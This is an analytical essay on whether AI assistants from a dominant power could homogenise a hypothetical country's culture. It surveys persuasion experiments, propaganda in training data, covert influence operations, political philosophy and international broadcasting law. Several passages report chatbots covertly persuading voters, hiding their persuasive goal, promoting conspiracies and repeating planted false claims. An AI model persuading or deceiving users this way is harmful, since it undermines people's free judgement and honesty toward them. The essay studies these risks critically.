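AI can persuade people outside the English-speaking world. Before recent elections, researchers had voters in three countries talk for about six minutes with a chatbot that promoted one candidate. American supporters of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris moved two to four points toward the other candidate on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland the shifts were about ten points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that about a third of the effect lasted for weeks, and that the effect fell by more than half when the chatbot could not use facts. Few people changed how they planned to vote, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants also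 changed their opinions in an experiment conducted entirely in Hebrew over the messaging service Telegram.

Americans had heard about Trump for years, which may explain why a chatbot persuaded them less. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points versus 5.4). Most people know a lot about how families in their own country behave, so customs might be harder for a foreign persuader to change than opinions on trade policy.

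Results from one country may not hold in another. Akbulut and colleagues found that outcomes in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indians were more willing to sign a petition or give money, though fewer of them ended up with stronger opinions. But these comparisons measure how often people did these things, not how much the AI added to what the cards achieved. Indians may sign more petitions whatever they have read.

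Labelling a chatbot as foreign made no detectable difference to how much it persuaded people in the one experiment that tested this directly. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, had 403 American adults debate a chatbot about government surveillance or social media. Half were told it was "DiscoveryAI", from an American company, and half that it was "ZhengheAI", from a Chinese one. Both were GPT-4o. Participants moved about ten points toward the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, but the study had no group that skipped the debate, so some of that movement may have had other causes. Before the debate, participants had less faith in the good intentions of the chatbot labelled Chinese, but they thought it just as competent. Only 10 of their 1,209 messages disparaged either chatbot or its origin.

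The label named a company, and neither topic concerned China. A chatbot that spoke for the Chinese government about Taiwan might well meet more resistance, and Serbian radio provoked hostility in Croatian villages even though it wasn't trying to persuade anyone. But a covert persuader would not attach a label. Josh Goldstein and colleagues, in *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024), gave Americans articles from covert campaigns that probably originated in Iran or Russia, without naming the source. About 24% of people who had not read an article agreed with its claims, compared with 47% of those who read the originals and 44% of those who read versions by GPT-3, a model that was already old.

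Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do may reduce its influence more than telling them where it comes from. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 people talked with a chatbot supposedly run by a campaign to promote a British policy, and disclosing its persuasive intent reduced its effect. One version of the notice quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal its goal. *Just the Facts* found no detectable reduction when researchers warned people that an AI would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory. However, its estimate was so imprecise that it could have missed a reduction of several points, so the two results may not conflict.

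The evidence on moral values is much weaker. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot shifted people's moral judgements and that the shift lasted at least two weeks. The study had only about 50 participants, and the two-week result barely reached statistical significance after the researchers removed two outliers. I would treat it as a reason to run a larger study.

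Religion matters particularly for a society like Kazanistan. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) examined models' advice to users considering a change of faith. Grok 4.20 gave strongly encouraging or discouraging answers more than 20% of the time for every religion in the study. At least five of the six models the paper highlights did so at least 10% of the time when the question concerned atheism, Buddhism or mainline Protestantism, among others. The study measured the advice, not its effect on users. Still, a government that regards conversion as a public matter would care about such advice, even though nobody had told the models to win converts.

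### Governments and the models

A government can influence what a model says without running a campaign. Chinese rules in force since 2023 require AI services for the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values". The rules apply inside China, but a developer that trains a model to comply may publish the same weights for the whole world. Kazanistan could run a Chinese open-weight model to protect its independence, then find that the model avoids certain subjects. The American government uses its purchasing power. The executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) requires federal agencies to buy only models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out. The order does not restrict what companies sell abroad, but a company may prefer to maintain one version for everyone.

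State media also get into training data. Hannah Waight and colleagues, in *Propaganda Is Already Influencing Large Language Models* (2025), found large amounts of material from China's Publicity Department in public Chinese-language training datasets. When they trained an open-weight model further on such material, it answered more favourably about China's leaders and institutions. Commercial models also answered more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English. A Chinese speaker in Malaysia may therefore get some of Beijing's view of China from an American assistant, without the company intending it.

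It is less clear whether deliberately planting text for models to find works. In 2025 the ratings company NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites in a third of its tests. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues then ran their own test and found such claims in only 5% of answers. They thought chatbots used the network's sites mainly on subjects that better sources had not covered. Small countries could be more exposed because fewer reliable outlets write about them.

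Governments have also used AI in covert campaigns. In May 2024 OpenAI described five operations, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that had used its models to write posts and articles. None had gained a meaningfully larger audience as a result. Those operations mostly published text. Hackenburg and colleagues cite newer reports of covert operations that use AI to converse with members of the public, the method that persuaded people in their experiments.

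The companies that make the models can limit such uses. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that AI could raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it. Telling the model to say only accurate things made it much less able to mislead, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracies. These safeguards protect foreign users only as long as the supplier chooses to keep them. The supplier also decides which positions its models will argue for, so Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuasive AI could give more power to the companies that build it than to the campaigns that use it.

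### What persuasion would add

Deliberate persuasion would probably change everyday customs less than defaults do. Defaults can change customs without anyone intending or funding the change, but a persuader has to get people's attention, compete with whatever else they hear, and keep going as the effect wears off. For example, selling Kazanistanis a good assistant would do more to make them write letters like Americans than arguing with them about how to write letters.

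Persuasion could matter more when a society makes a decision that is hard to undo. Suppose Kazanistan holds a referendum on opening its reserved offices, and 49.5% of voters are in favour. Covertly persuading another 1% of voters would be enough to pass the measure. Most of those voters might return to their earlier view within a year, but the law would remain, and their children would grow up with it. Persuasion could also help the dominant power secure a trade agreement or a long contract for its AI, after which incentives and defaults would spread its culture without further persuasion.

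Opponents of the change could use AI too. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, a later correction reversed the effect of misleading arguments, so opponents could win some voters back if they knew that someone was trying to persuade those voters and had a comparable model. If the only supplier were foreign, they would need its permission to use its models for this.

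## Whether convergence that nobody forced wrongs anyone

A government that secretly sways a foreign referendum wrongs the voters it deceives. It is harder to find a wrong when Kazanistanis change their habits one at a time, each for good reasons, and notice after forty years that they live much as people do everywhere else.

The argument that unforced convergence can wrong a people starts from the people's interest in keeping its own institutions and traditions. A dominant power can bring these to an end without forcing anyone. The members' separate choices, however free, are not a decision by the people, so the people never agreed to the loss. The loss can therefore be a wrong and not just a misfortune.

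People often lose valuable things without anyone wronging them. A baker whose customers prefer the new shop across the road may lose his business, but he has no complaint against them. Anyone who claims that unforced convergence wrongs a people therefore has to show how a people that loses its culture differs from the baker.

### Why people need a culture, and whether it must be their own

In *National Self-Determination* (1990), the philosophers Margalit and Raz argue that people's well-being depends on goals and relationships that only a culture makes possible. Careers, friendships and marriages rest on shared expectations about what they involve. Membership in a culture also gives people a secure identity, because they do not have to earn it. In Margalit and Raz's example, a person has to achieve something to be a good Irishman, but not to be an Irishman. If a culture decays, its members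 have fewer and less attractive options, and they are less likely to succeed at those that remain. They can move into another culture, but doing so is slow and painful, and few people complete the move.

Margalit and Raz limit this argument by holding that a group's interests count morally only because of their value to individuals, so a culture can decline a long way without much harm to its members. A culture that depends on exploiting people may have no claim to protection.

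Young Kazanistanis may well end up with more options than their parents had. Convergence does the most harm to people who are too old to change. A seventy-year-old widow knows how to receive a condolence visit, but her neighbours' children send her a kind message from their phones instead.

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka argues that people need a secure culture to be free, because they choose how to live from the options their culture offers. Peetush, in *Justice, Diversity, and Dialogue*, finds this ironic. Kymlicka particularly wanted to help Canada's First Nations, but they seek collective rights partly so that their institutions can pursue a shared idea of the good life, which limits individual choice. Because Kymlicka's argument rests on individual choice, it supports protecting Kazanistan's language and literature, but not reserving its high offices for one religion.

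Jeremy Waldron accepts that people need cultural materials but denies that these must come from a single culture. In *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative*, he describes a San Franciscan of Irish ancestry who learns Spanish, eats Chinese food, listens to Verdi and practises Buddhist meditation, and he thinks such a life can go well. He also warns that loyalty to a real community consists as much of old hatreds as of old traditions. *Liberal Multiculturalism Reconsidered* cites him in arguing that Kymlicka's concern with freedom counts against Kymlicka's own conclusion, because people can fully evaluate their values only if they can compare them with those of other cultures.

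But Waldron's San Franciscan relies on other people to keep up the traditions he samples. If every city offered the same mixture, residents could still choose from all of it, but fewer places would produce anything to add to it. An AI assistant can describe the marriage customs of a hundred societies to anyone who wants to compare them, but the assistants in Jeripity Venkata's audit gave mostly individualist advice to users from nine of the ten countries.

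### When a culture has ended

A people cannot have a claim to keep everything as it was, because cultures change all the time. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that cultures survive by changing. *Cultural Success* (Patten 2008) summarizes the objection that people who want their culture to last mainly need the freedom to adapt it, which ordinary liberal rights already give them.

Appiah (2006), in *The Case for Contamination*, makes a similar point with clothes. The printed cloth that many people regard as traditional West African dress arrived in the nineteenth century, when Dutch merchants sold Javanese batiks there. Every living culture is already a mixture, so something foreign cannot end it merely by arriving.

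Patten looks for a test to distinguish a culture that has changed from one that has disappeared. Quebec's Quiet Revolution in the 1950s and 1960s sharply reduced the Catholic Church's role in politics, education and family life. Quebecers gave up things that had seemed fundamental, yet Patten and Kymlicka both think their culture survived with a changed character. Patten concludes that the loss of fundamental beliefs and practices is not enough to end a culture, and that how the loss came about also matters.

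In a later article, *Rethinking Culture* (2011), Patten proposes that people share a culture when they were shaped by the same institutions and practices, separate from those that shaped other people. Quebec passes this test because its own families, schools and broadcasters shaped the generation after the Quiet Revolution. A country could begin to fail the test while keeping most of its customs. If children in Kazanistan and Ohio learn from the same assistant how to apologize, write a letter and think about marriage, they share part of their upbringing, even if the Kazanistani children still fast and pray as their parents did.

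Many people expect modern life to weaken tradition wherever it arrives, whatever the people there believe. Talhelm calls this "radiation theory" in *Why globalization might be pushing cultures farther apart*. The World Values Survey is good evidence against it, but the argument depends only on the weaker claim that unforced influence can end a tradition, which is true at least of languages.

### Parents who choose the more useful language

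Suppose 1,000 families speak a small language, and each must decide whether to raise its child in that language or in the language of the capital. The capital's language brings better jobs, worth 10 units to the family. Living among speakers of the small language is worth 20 units to each family if all 1,000 keep it, and proportionally less if fewer do.

A family that switches gains 10 units and loses only 0.02 units of the shared benefit. Its switch also takes about 20 units in total from the other 999 families, but it has no reason to count their loss. So every family switches, and each ends up with 10 units instead of 20.

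Now suppose that living among speakers of the small language is worth only 5 units. Every family still switches, but each ends up better off, with 10 units instead of 5. The parents' choices alone would not show whether the language had been worth 20 units or 5. A vote would, because the families would all support a rule against switching if it was worth 20 and oppose one if it was worth 5. This is the best reason to deny that free choices amount to a people's consent. The loss that families ignore here is like the loss of distinctiveness that writers ignore in the model of Thejaswi and colleagues.

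Parents can often raise a child in both languages, which avoids much of the problem. Where they don't, the loss falls mainly on the older generation. A child who grows up speaking only Spanish may not miss Quechua, though her grandmother misses talking to her. A community could vote sincerely on the change before it happened and again sixty years later, and reach opposite answers. It is not obvious which vote should count as the people's view.

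Taylor's *The Politics of Recognition* describes a Quebec law that bars French speakers and immigrants from sending their children to English-language schools, though Canadian English speakers may. Another law requires businesses with more than fifty employees to operate in French. A government could justify some measures by treating French as a resource for anyone who wants it, like clean air or a public park. Taylor thinks these laws go further, because they try to ensure that there will be people in the future who want to use French.

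Taylor argues that such laws are compatible with liberalism. He distinguishes fundamental liberties, such as free speech and the free practice of religion, from lesser privileges, such as choosing the language of a shop sign. He holds that a majority may never infringe the liberties but may restrict the privileges for a strong reason, such as cultural survival.

Habermas, in *Multiculturalism*, replies that cultures can't be conserved like endangered species, because a tradition continues by convincing the people who grow up in it. The state can make this possible, but if it guaranteed a tradition's survival, it would take away members' freedom to reject the tradition, and they need that freedom to make it their own. Habermas adds that even a secure majority culture stays alive only by revising itself, sometimes so much that it breaks with its own traditions.

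This is a strong objection to guaranteeing survival, but Quebec's school law doesn't guarantee it. A graduate of a French school can marry an English speaker and move to Toronto. The law influences what children start with and lets them reject it as adults. It is also a reply to Scheffler, since no parent could solve the language problem by using her individual freedoms. Patten makes the general point that a culture's members sometimes need public institutions to act together and adapt. The law does override parents who care little about French and a lot about their children's prospects, and those parents have a real complaint.

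So if a people is able to pass such a law, debates it openly and decides against it, it has consented in about the only way a people can. It has not consented if nobody noticed the question in time, or if its trade agreements or AI contracts prevented it from acting.

### Who could have done the wrong

Showing that a people did not consent does not show that someone wronged it, since the baker did not consent either and was not wronged. Margalit and Raz explain why a people has an interest in its culture, but they set aside the claims that poorer countries make against multinational companies, which would be the closest precedent for a complaint about AI.

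The political philosopher Iris Marion Young offers a better basis for one in *Self-determination as non-domination* (2005). Peoples live alongside one another and share problems, so what one group does often affects what others can do. Young therefore understands self-determination as freedom from domination by other groups, rather than simply being left alone. It also requires groups whose actions seriously affect you to listen to you and negotiate.

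By this standard, the dominant power does no wrong when one of its firms sells an assistant that Kazanistanis like. But suppose Kazanistan's parliament asks for a version that treats marriage as a matter for families as well as couples. If the firm refuses even to discuss it, and Kazanistan has no other supplier, then a foreign company is deciding a question that Kazanistan tried to decide for itself. Kazanistan then has a complaint that the baker doesn't, because he never had a right to govern the street.

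Under Young's standard, whether a people is wronged depends on how others treat its attempts to govern itself, not on how similar societies become. Two countries could converge almost completely without either wronging the other. A country could also be wronged in this way and stay distinct, for instance if its AI supplier ignored every request but its people disliked the assistant and seldom used it.

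### Convergence as a gain

In *Creative Destruction* (2002), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that trade makes societies more like each other while giving each person more to choose from. He sees no reason to value variety between societies above variety within them, since people can enjoy only the variety that reaches them. Trade has also helped create cultures that people now regard as local, such as that of Trinidad's steel bands, which made their instruments from oil drums. Cowen admits that contact with a larger culture can destroy the shared outlook that made a small one creative.

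Appiah holds that moral concern is properly for individuals, not nations or peoples. He calls it "deeply condescending" to treat people in poorer countries as blank slates on which global capitalism writes. He argues that if they stop wearing traditional clothes because they can no longer afford them, the problem is poverty, but if they grow richer and still prefer T-shirts, that is their choice. Outsiders who then complain about authenticity are, in his view, telling them what to value in their own traditions.

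Appiah's distinction also applies to AI. A Kazanistani who uses a foreign assistant because nobody has built a good local one resembles the person who can't afford traditional dress. Her choice shows that she wants an assistant, but not that she wants its habits.

The blogger Scott Alexander denies that the spreading culture belongs to the West. *How's it going with the universal cultural takeover* describes his 2016 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, who had called that culture Western. Alexander replied that Western civilization, which he associates with maypoles and copying Latin manuscripts, is already dead. In his metaphor, it "summoned an alien entity" that destroyed it and then moved on to the rest of the world. He calls the entity universal culture, meaning whatever people adopt when they are free to choose. His examples include Coca-Cola, which spreads because people like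 the taste, and modern medicine, which spreads because it works. He adds that Britain lost its traditional culture earlier than other places because it industrialized first.

If Alexander is right, which country leads in AI should make little difference. Some evidence fits this, since studies comparing Western and Chinese models did not consistently find that each model reflected its makers' culture. But the models may have learned from similar text and feedback.

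What wins is also not always good for people. In the language example, every family chooses to switch even when this leaves all of them worse off. Some things spread for reasons unrelated to their merits. English is useful largely because so many people already speak it, and GPT-4o suggested Christmas to Indian writers who had expressed no preference for it. Alexander's account fits antibiotics better than it fits either of these cases.

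The case for welcoming convergence is strongest when respect for individual rights is spreading. Tan (2005), in *International Toleration*, objects that Rawlsian toleration leaves liberal peoples with no principled basis for criticizing decent peoples, even when they restrict their members' liberty. Tan argues that only liberal societies meet the standard for toleration, but he separates judging a society from intervening in it. Someone who agrees with him should be pleased if Kazanistan opens its reserved offices to minority faiths because its young people have come to think the rule unfair. Nobody invaded or threatened the country, and a capable woman of a minority faith can now become a minister. Other Kazanistanis may miss the old arrangement, but it is hard to see how they could have a right to keep her out of office.

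Peetush replies that individual rights usually come with assumptions about what is private, where religion belongs and who or what can have a claim to justice. Many Aboriginal people in Canada, for example, regard the land as part of themselves. A theory that treats nature as a matter of personal belief, outside the basic questions of justice, therefore excludes their view before any discussion starts. Taylor similarly denies that liberalism is neutral between cultures. He says it grew partly out of Christianity's division between church and state and is itself "a fighting creed".

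A young Kazanistani might learn from an assistant that barring people from office because of their religion is unjust. From the same conversations she might pick up the idea that faith is a private matter and that a marriage concerns only two people. She could reject the religious bar on office without accepting either of these ideas. Societies can adopt some ideas without others, much as Japan adopted the research university but kept its own ways of hiring and paying professors. But Japan's government and universities made those decisions deliberately. Separating ideas is harder when people absorb them together from answers to private questions.

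### One culture and one set of mistakes

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that human beings are fallible and need different "experiments of living" to find out which ways of life are good. He credited Europe's progress to its diversity of character and culture, and worried that Europeans were losing this diversity as they read the same things and went to the same places. Yet in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he wrote that Bretons and Basques were better off as part of France. Mill valued variety for what people could learn from it, and did not think every people had a claim to survive as a distinct culture.

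Cultural variety makes it less likely that everybody adopts a disastrous practice at once. Suppose a culture has a one-in-ten chance each century of adopting a disastrous practice that its members cannot recognize as disastrous. In a world with a single culture, there is a 10% chance that everybody makes this mistake. In a world of ten independent cultures of equal size, one of them makes it on average, and the others can see what happens. The expected number of victims is the same in both worlds, but the chance that all ten cultures make the mistake is only one in ten billion, so there is almost always a culture that avoided it and that the others can learn from.

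The benefit depends on countries experimenting independently. If officials, teachers and parents in ten countries all take advice from the same AI model, those countries are not running ten separate experiments, even if their flags and food differ.

The economist Robin Hanson fears that the world has already lost most of this protection. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes him as writing that hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones, and these to a single culture of the world's elite. According to *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, he thinks competition between species matters more in evolution than competition within them, and that the same holds for cultures. In the past, famine and war destroyed societies with harmful norms. Now there are far fewer cultures, and they are so rich and peaceful that they rarely die out.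 Their values still change quickly, but nothing removes the harmful changes. Hanson considers falling birth rates a symptom of this drift.

Hanson's description fits elites better than whole populations. National values moved apart on most of the World Values Survey's questions, but more educated people around the world hold values closer to those of the West. Falling birth rates are weak evidence for drift, because higher wages and contraception could lower them in very different cultures. His argument also treats survival as a measure of success, but a society can outlast its neighbours by conquering them or by denying women any choice about having children. Nobody should want to bring back famine and war to eliminate bad ideas. It is more plausible that people in a world with one culture would be slow to notice its mistakes.

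Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, are more optimistic about correcting mistakes from within. Their paper is part of a recent debate among longtermists, who give great weight to how the distant future goes. They argue that voters only have to notice that things are going badly and remove the government, without knowing which policy is best. But this method fails if everyone shares a mistaken idea of what it means for things to go well. People often discover such mistakes by seeing how others live, so democracies rely partly on variety outside their borders to correct their errors.

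The philosopher William MacAskill recommends a "morally exploratory world" in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) because he fears that one set of values could take hold permanently before anyone knows whether it is right. Goldstein and Salib doubt that this is likely. They point out that an influential argument for such lock-in assumes a single institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, which has never existed. The dominant power in a formally tolerant order does not have that degree of dominance either. Convergence also differs from lock-in because a common culture could still change.

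Goldstein and Salib also think that open exchange can produce moral progress. A group that wants to avoid unwelcome moral truths must cut itself off from other people, and it falls behind as a result. Their argument holds only "if open exchange tends toward truth rather than mere memetic fitness", meaning an idea's ability to spread. Alexander's universal culture is most open to doubt on this point, because he defines it by what spreads. With the abolition of slavery, the better view eventually prevailed almost everywhere. But an assistant's default can spread without anyone being persuaded that it is right, so its spread is no evidence that it is.

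Variety also harms people, because some experiments fail and most of the people living in them were born there and didn't choose to take part. The need for experiments is therefore a better argument for preserving societies that people can leave than for preserving every society. Rawls requires decent peoples to allow emigration. The need for experiments gives everyone a reason to regret the loss of Kazanistan's way of life, but it does not oblige young Kazanistanis to keep living that way so that others can learn from them.

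### A generation in Kazanistan

Suppose the dominant power's assistant reaches Kazanistan in 2030. It speaks the language well, obeys local law and never tries to persuade anyone. By 2055, most Kazanistanis under 35 write to their elders the same way they write to their friends, and believe that people should marry without asking their parents and that any citizen should be able to hold any office.

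Waldron and Appiah would ask these young people whether they wanted the old ways back, and would accept it if they said no. The young people began using the assistant at six, so they arguably never chose their values, but neither did their grandparents. The grandparents got their values from parents and teachers in Kazanistan, who had to live with the adults they raised and could argue with one another about how to raise them, whereas the assistant's designers worked abroad and answered to nobody in Kazanistan.

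Margalit and Raz would compare how people's lives had gone. If the young are thriving and their grandparents feel like strangers at family weddings, that is a reason to help the grandparents but a weak reason to reverse the change. Patten's test is whether Kazanistan's own families and schools still mainly raise its children. Followers of Alexander should compare Kazanistan with a neighbouring country. If young people there changed in the same way while using a model that their own government had built from local material, the dominant power's culture probably doesn't explain the change.

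Taylor's view would have allowed the government to act early, for example by requiring schools to use a tutor trained on Kazanistani material. Habermas could accept this too, provided students remained free to criticize what the tutor taught. Neither view would support stopping adults from using the foreign assistant.

The opening of the offices and the change in marriage may deserve different verdicts. Suppose the young argue publicly for opening the offices, religious leaders answer them, and the country's representative bodies agree to the change. Then the people has decided, and it doesn't matter that the idea came from abroad. Tan would welcome the result, and Rawls would not object to how it came about.

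Marriage in Kazanistan changed without any debate, as hundreds of thousands of people asked the assistant about their own situations and it usually began by asking what they themselves wanted. That alone wrongs nobody. Kazanistanis would have a fair complaint against the supplier if it had known about the effect on marriage and refused their government's request to change it, or against their government if it saw the change coming and never raised it.

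Kazanistan could still hold the debate in 2055, but by then many voters would have grown up with the assistant, and some would ask it to help them prepare.

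## Whether a minimal order should limit cross-border persuasion

Kazanistan's government might want to have this debate before 2055. It could ask other countries to agree to limit what foreign governments and firms may do to change its people's minds. Governments have written such rules for radio and later for satellite television, but most of them had little effect.

### Coercion and free expression in current law

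International law already forbids one state to intervene in another's affairs, but the ban is narrow. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that every state may freely choose its political, economic, social and cultural system, and that another state intervenes unlawfully when it uses coercion to affect that choice. American support for the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government, met this test. Nicaragua also complained that the United States had ended its economic aid, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90% and then stopped all trade, but the court did not regard these measures as a breach.

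This is close to the rule of a formally tolerant order, but it allows more than Rawls does, since he counts economic sanctions against a decent people as a failure of toleration. If a trade embargo is not unlawful coercion, a chatbot's argument or default setting can hardly be. Cutting off the AI that runs a country's hospitals might be different, because the court ruled only on the measures Nicaragua had complained of, and a government can keep working after it loses a sugar market.

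Covert persuasion is hard to classify under the test. A foreign government that deceives a voter has not threatened her, but she has not made up her mind freely either. Germany's government argued in 2021 that spreading disinformation to incite riots and disrupt a foreign election could be akin to coercion. That position would cover extreme cases, but not an assistant that slips a one-sided argument into its career advice.

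Human rights law protects much of what a limit on persuasion would restrict. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) gives everyone the right to seek, receive and impart information and ideas "regardless of frontiers". A government may restrict this right only by law, and only where necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. Article 20 requires states to prohibit propaganda for war. The Covenant gives no right of expression to a foreign government or an AI model. But a Kazanistani has a right to find out what a foreign government thinks, so even a ban on that government's speech needs a justification.

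### Rules for radio and satellite television

The League of Nations' *International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace* (1936) was an attempt to limit persuasion itself. Its members promised to stop broadcasts from their territory that incited war or acts against another member's internal order or security. They also promised to stop statements likely to harm international understanding if the broadcaster knew, or ought to have known, that they were false. Governments had to hold private stations to the same rules through their licences.

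Some of the countries that most worried the others stayed out of the convention. The Poverty Bay Herald's *Influence of Radio* (1936) reported that Italy withdrew its delegation during the conference. Neither Germany nor Japan signed. Belgium signed but declared that it might still jam improper broadcasts from abroad. Spain reserved the right to stop propaganda by any means if the convention's procedure proved too slow.

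The convention survived the war, but its membership changed in the 1980s. According to the UN's record of League of Nations treaties, the Netherlands, France, Australia and Britain gave notice of withdrawal between 1982 and 1985. The Soviet Union, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Afghanistan and Mongolia joined in roughly the same years. All six refused to let one side take a dispute to court without the other's consent. Four of them, including the Soviet Union, also claimed a right to take their own measures to protect their interests. The Soviet Union was jamming Western radio stations at the time.

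France explained that the convention did not seem compatible with its broadcasting law of 1982. That law had ended the state's monopoly, whereas the convention required the government to control what every station said about other countries. An AI treaty on the same model would similarly require the dominant power to supervise what its firms' assistants tell foreigners, which would give its government more influence over those foreigners.

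The UN General Assembly's *Principles Governing the Use by States of Artificial Earth Satellites* (1982) relied on consent instead. A state planning satellite television for another country was to notify that country's government, consult it on request, and begin only under an agreement with it. Separate technical rules covered signals that unavoidably crossed a border. States were also to be responsible for broadcasts by companies under their jurisdiction.

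The UN General Assembly adopted these principles by 107 votes to 13, with 13 abstentions. Western states voted against them, according to *Das Satellitendirektfernsehen und die Vereinten Nationen* (1984). The resolution was not binding, and satellite television spread without a general system of consent.

Governments that disliked foreign channels found other ways to keep them out. China restricted private satellite dishes in 1993. The next year Star TV, Rupert Murdoch's Hong Kong broadcaster, dropped the BBC's news channel from its signal to China. It did so because Murdoch wanted access to the Chinese market, not because a treaty required it.

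### Support for local culture

UNESCO's *Convention on the Protection and Promotion of the Diversity of Cultural Expressions* (2005) confirms that governments may support culture at home through subsidies, public broadcasting, language rules and measures that make room for domestic works among those available. It does not restrict foreign speech, and governments may not use it to infringe human rights. Those that act under it should also promote openness to other cultures. A government that decides a form of expression is at risk of extinction may take "all appropriate measures" to save it, but must then report them to an international committee, which can only make recommendations.

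The convention has two weaknesses as a protection against homogenization by AI. It covers only "cultural expressions", which come from people's creativity and have cultural content. A film or a song qualifies, but an AI's advice about a mother-in-law or the tone of a request for leave may not. The convention also leaves its members' duties under other treaties unchanged, so a country that has promised free trade in digital services cannot use it to escape that promise. The United States voted against the convention and has never joined it.

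The European Union and Canada both have strong rules of this kind for streaming. The EU's directive on audiovisual media requires European works to make up at least 30% of a streaming service's catalogue, and it lets member states require services to invest in local production. In November 2026 the European Commission postponed a revision of the directive until early 2027, according to Satellifacts' *Directive SMA : report de sa révision au premier trimestre 2027* (2026).

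The Commission also checks how far member states go. In September it rejected Germany's planned investment duty in its current form. WKÖ (2026), Austria's chamber of commerce, opposes such duties and cites press reports that the Commission questioned whether the duty was proportionate and found no evidence to support the amount.

Canada had more trouble because the United States, which supplies most of its streaming services, objected. In May 2026 Canada's broadcasting regulator told large services to put 15% of their Canadian revenue into Canadian content, three times the earlier rate. The US ambassador and the American studios' association opposed this while the two governments were discussing their trade agreement. AP's *Canadian government tells regulator to back off on charging streamers* (2026) reports that in June the government told the regulator to back down and promised C$600 million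 of public money instead. The culture minister said that American objections were not the only reason for the decision.

The dispute then moved to rules about how easily viewers can find Canadian programmes. *CRTC to go ahead with implementing Cancon streaming rules* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that these rules played a role in ending trade talks with the United States, and that the regulator decided in August to proceed anyway. Prime Minister Mark Carney said that the American demands would have affected Canada's ability to protect its culture, including the French language. The existing trade agreement exempts Canada's cultural industries from most of its rules but lets the United States retaliate with measures of equal commercial effect.

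UNESCO is now working out how to apply its convention to AI. The convention's members are 160 states and the EU, according to IFCCD, an international federation that campaigns for cultural diversity. In February 2026 the convention's committee recommended that the members adopt an additional protocol for the digital environment. Support was nearly unanimous, according to the federation's Canadian member, CDCE (2026). The members next meet in 2027, and in 2025 CDCE expected that they could adopt a protocol in 2029 at the earliest.

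So far the campaigners have concentrated on artists. IFCCD wants stronger copyright and has serious reservations about recognizing a "right to use AI" in the name of artistic freedom. UN News' *Artists face steep income decline due to AI, UNESCO finds* (2026) describes a similar concern in UNESCO's latest monitoring report. An independent group of advisers that UNESCO set up took a broader view in a 2025 report, summarized in NEMO's *Expert report explores how AI is transforming culture*. The group called on governments to counter "algorithmic homogenisation" and to include culture in their national AI strategies.

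At a UNESCO forum in Riyadh in September 2026, the head of Saudi Arabia's AI authority said that countries should share common principles but tailor their policies to their own priorities and cultures, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026). A government could cite this idea to get either a school tutor that understands local manners or an assistant that will not discuss religious dissent.

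### Six possible rules

A minimal international order could leave cross-border persuasion alone, adopt one of five kinds of rule, or combine several of them.

| Option | Influence it reaches | Private firms | Cost to speakers and listeners | Who could enforce it | How a ruler could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | None | Free to persuade, or to stay silent | None from the rule itself | Needs no enforcement | Block services at home, as now |
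| Disclosure of foreign-government direction | Persuasion on a government's behalf | Bound when they act for a government | Low, though a label can discredit honest speakers | Regulators and courts | Label critics as foreign agents |
| Ban on covert or manipulative persuasion by states | Secret or deceptive campaigns | Bound when they act for a government | Low for open speakers | Auditors with access to suppliers' records | Call unwelcome arguments manipulative |
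| Prior consent | Any service that needs approval | Bound | High | The receiving government | Refuse every service that carries criticism |
| Locally chosen defaults and public support | Defaults, and the loss of local work | Bound as a condition of sale | Low if users can switch, plus taxes | Regulators and large buyers | Make the official default compulsory |
| Quotas or exclusion | Imported works, or a whole service | Bound | Moderate for quotas, high for exclusion | The receiving government | Exclude whatever it cannot control |

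With no limit, nobody has to define propaganda, and members of a minority faith can hear foreign arguments for equal rights. But Star TV's decision shows that speech can disappear without a rule against it. A government that controls a large market can get a firm to drop another speaker, and the firm does not have to tell its audience why.

A disclosure rule would require anyone who tries to persuade people abroad on a government's behalf to say so. Since 1938, the United States has required people who act for foreign principals on its territory to register. A notice on an AI assistant should include what the government wants the assistant to achieve, since knowing a chatbot's purpose seems to protect people more than knowing its origin.

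Russia's law on "foreign agents" shows how a ruler can abuse disclosure rules. From 2012 it applied to organizations that took foreign money and engaged in loosely defined political activity. Russia later extended it to journalists, and then to anyone the authorities considered under foreign influence. The European Court of Human Rights found in 2022 that the law violated freedom of association. An international rule would be harder to misuse if only people acting on a foreign government's instructions had to disclose, and foreign money or contacts alone did not trigger the duty.

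A ban on covert or manipulative persuasion would go further and forbid governments to hide their part in a campaign, to deceive the people it targets, or to order or pay a firm to do either. Concealment is easier to define than manipulation. An appeal to guilt may be manipulative, or it may be a fair response to an injustice, and a ruler would have an interest in confusing the two. The EU's AI Act limits this problem by prohibiting AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only if they distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

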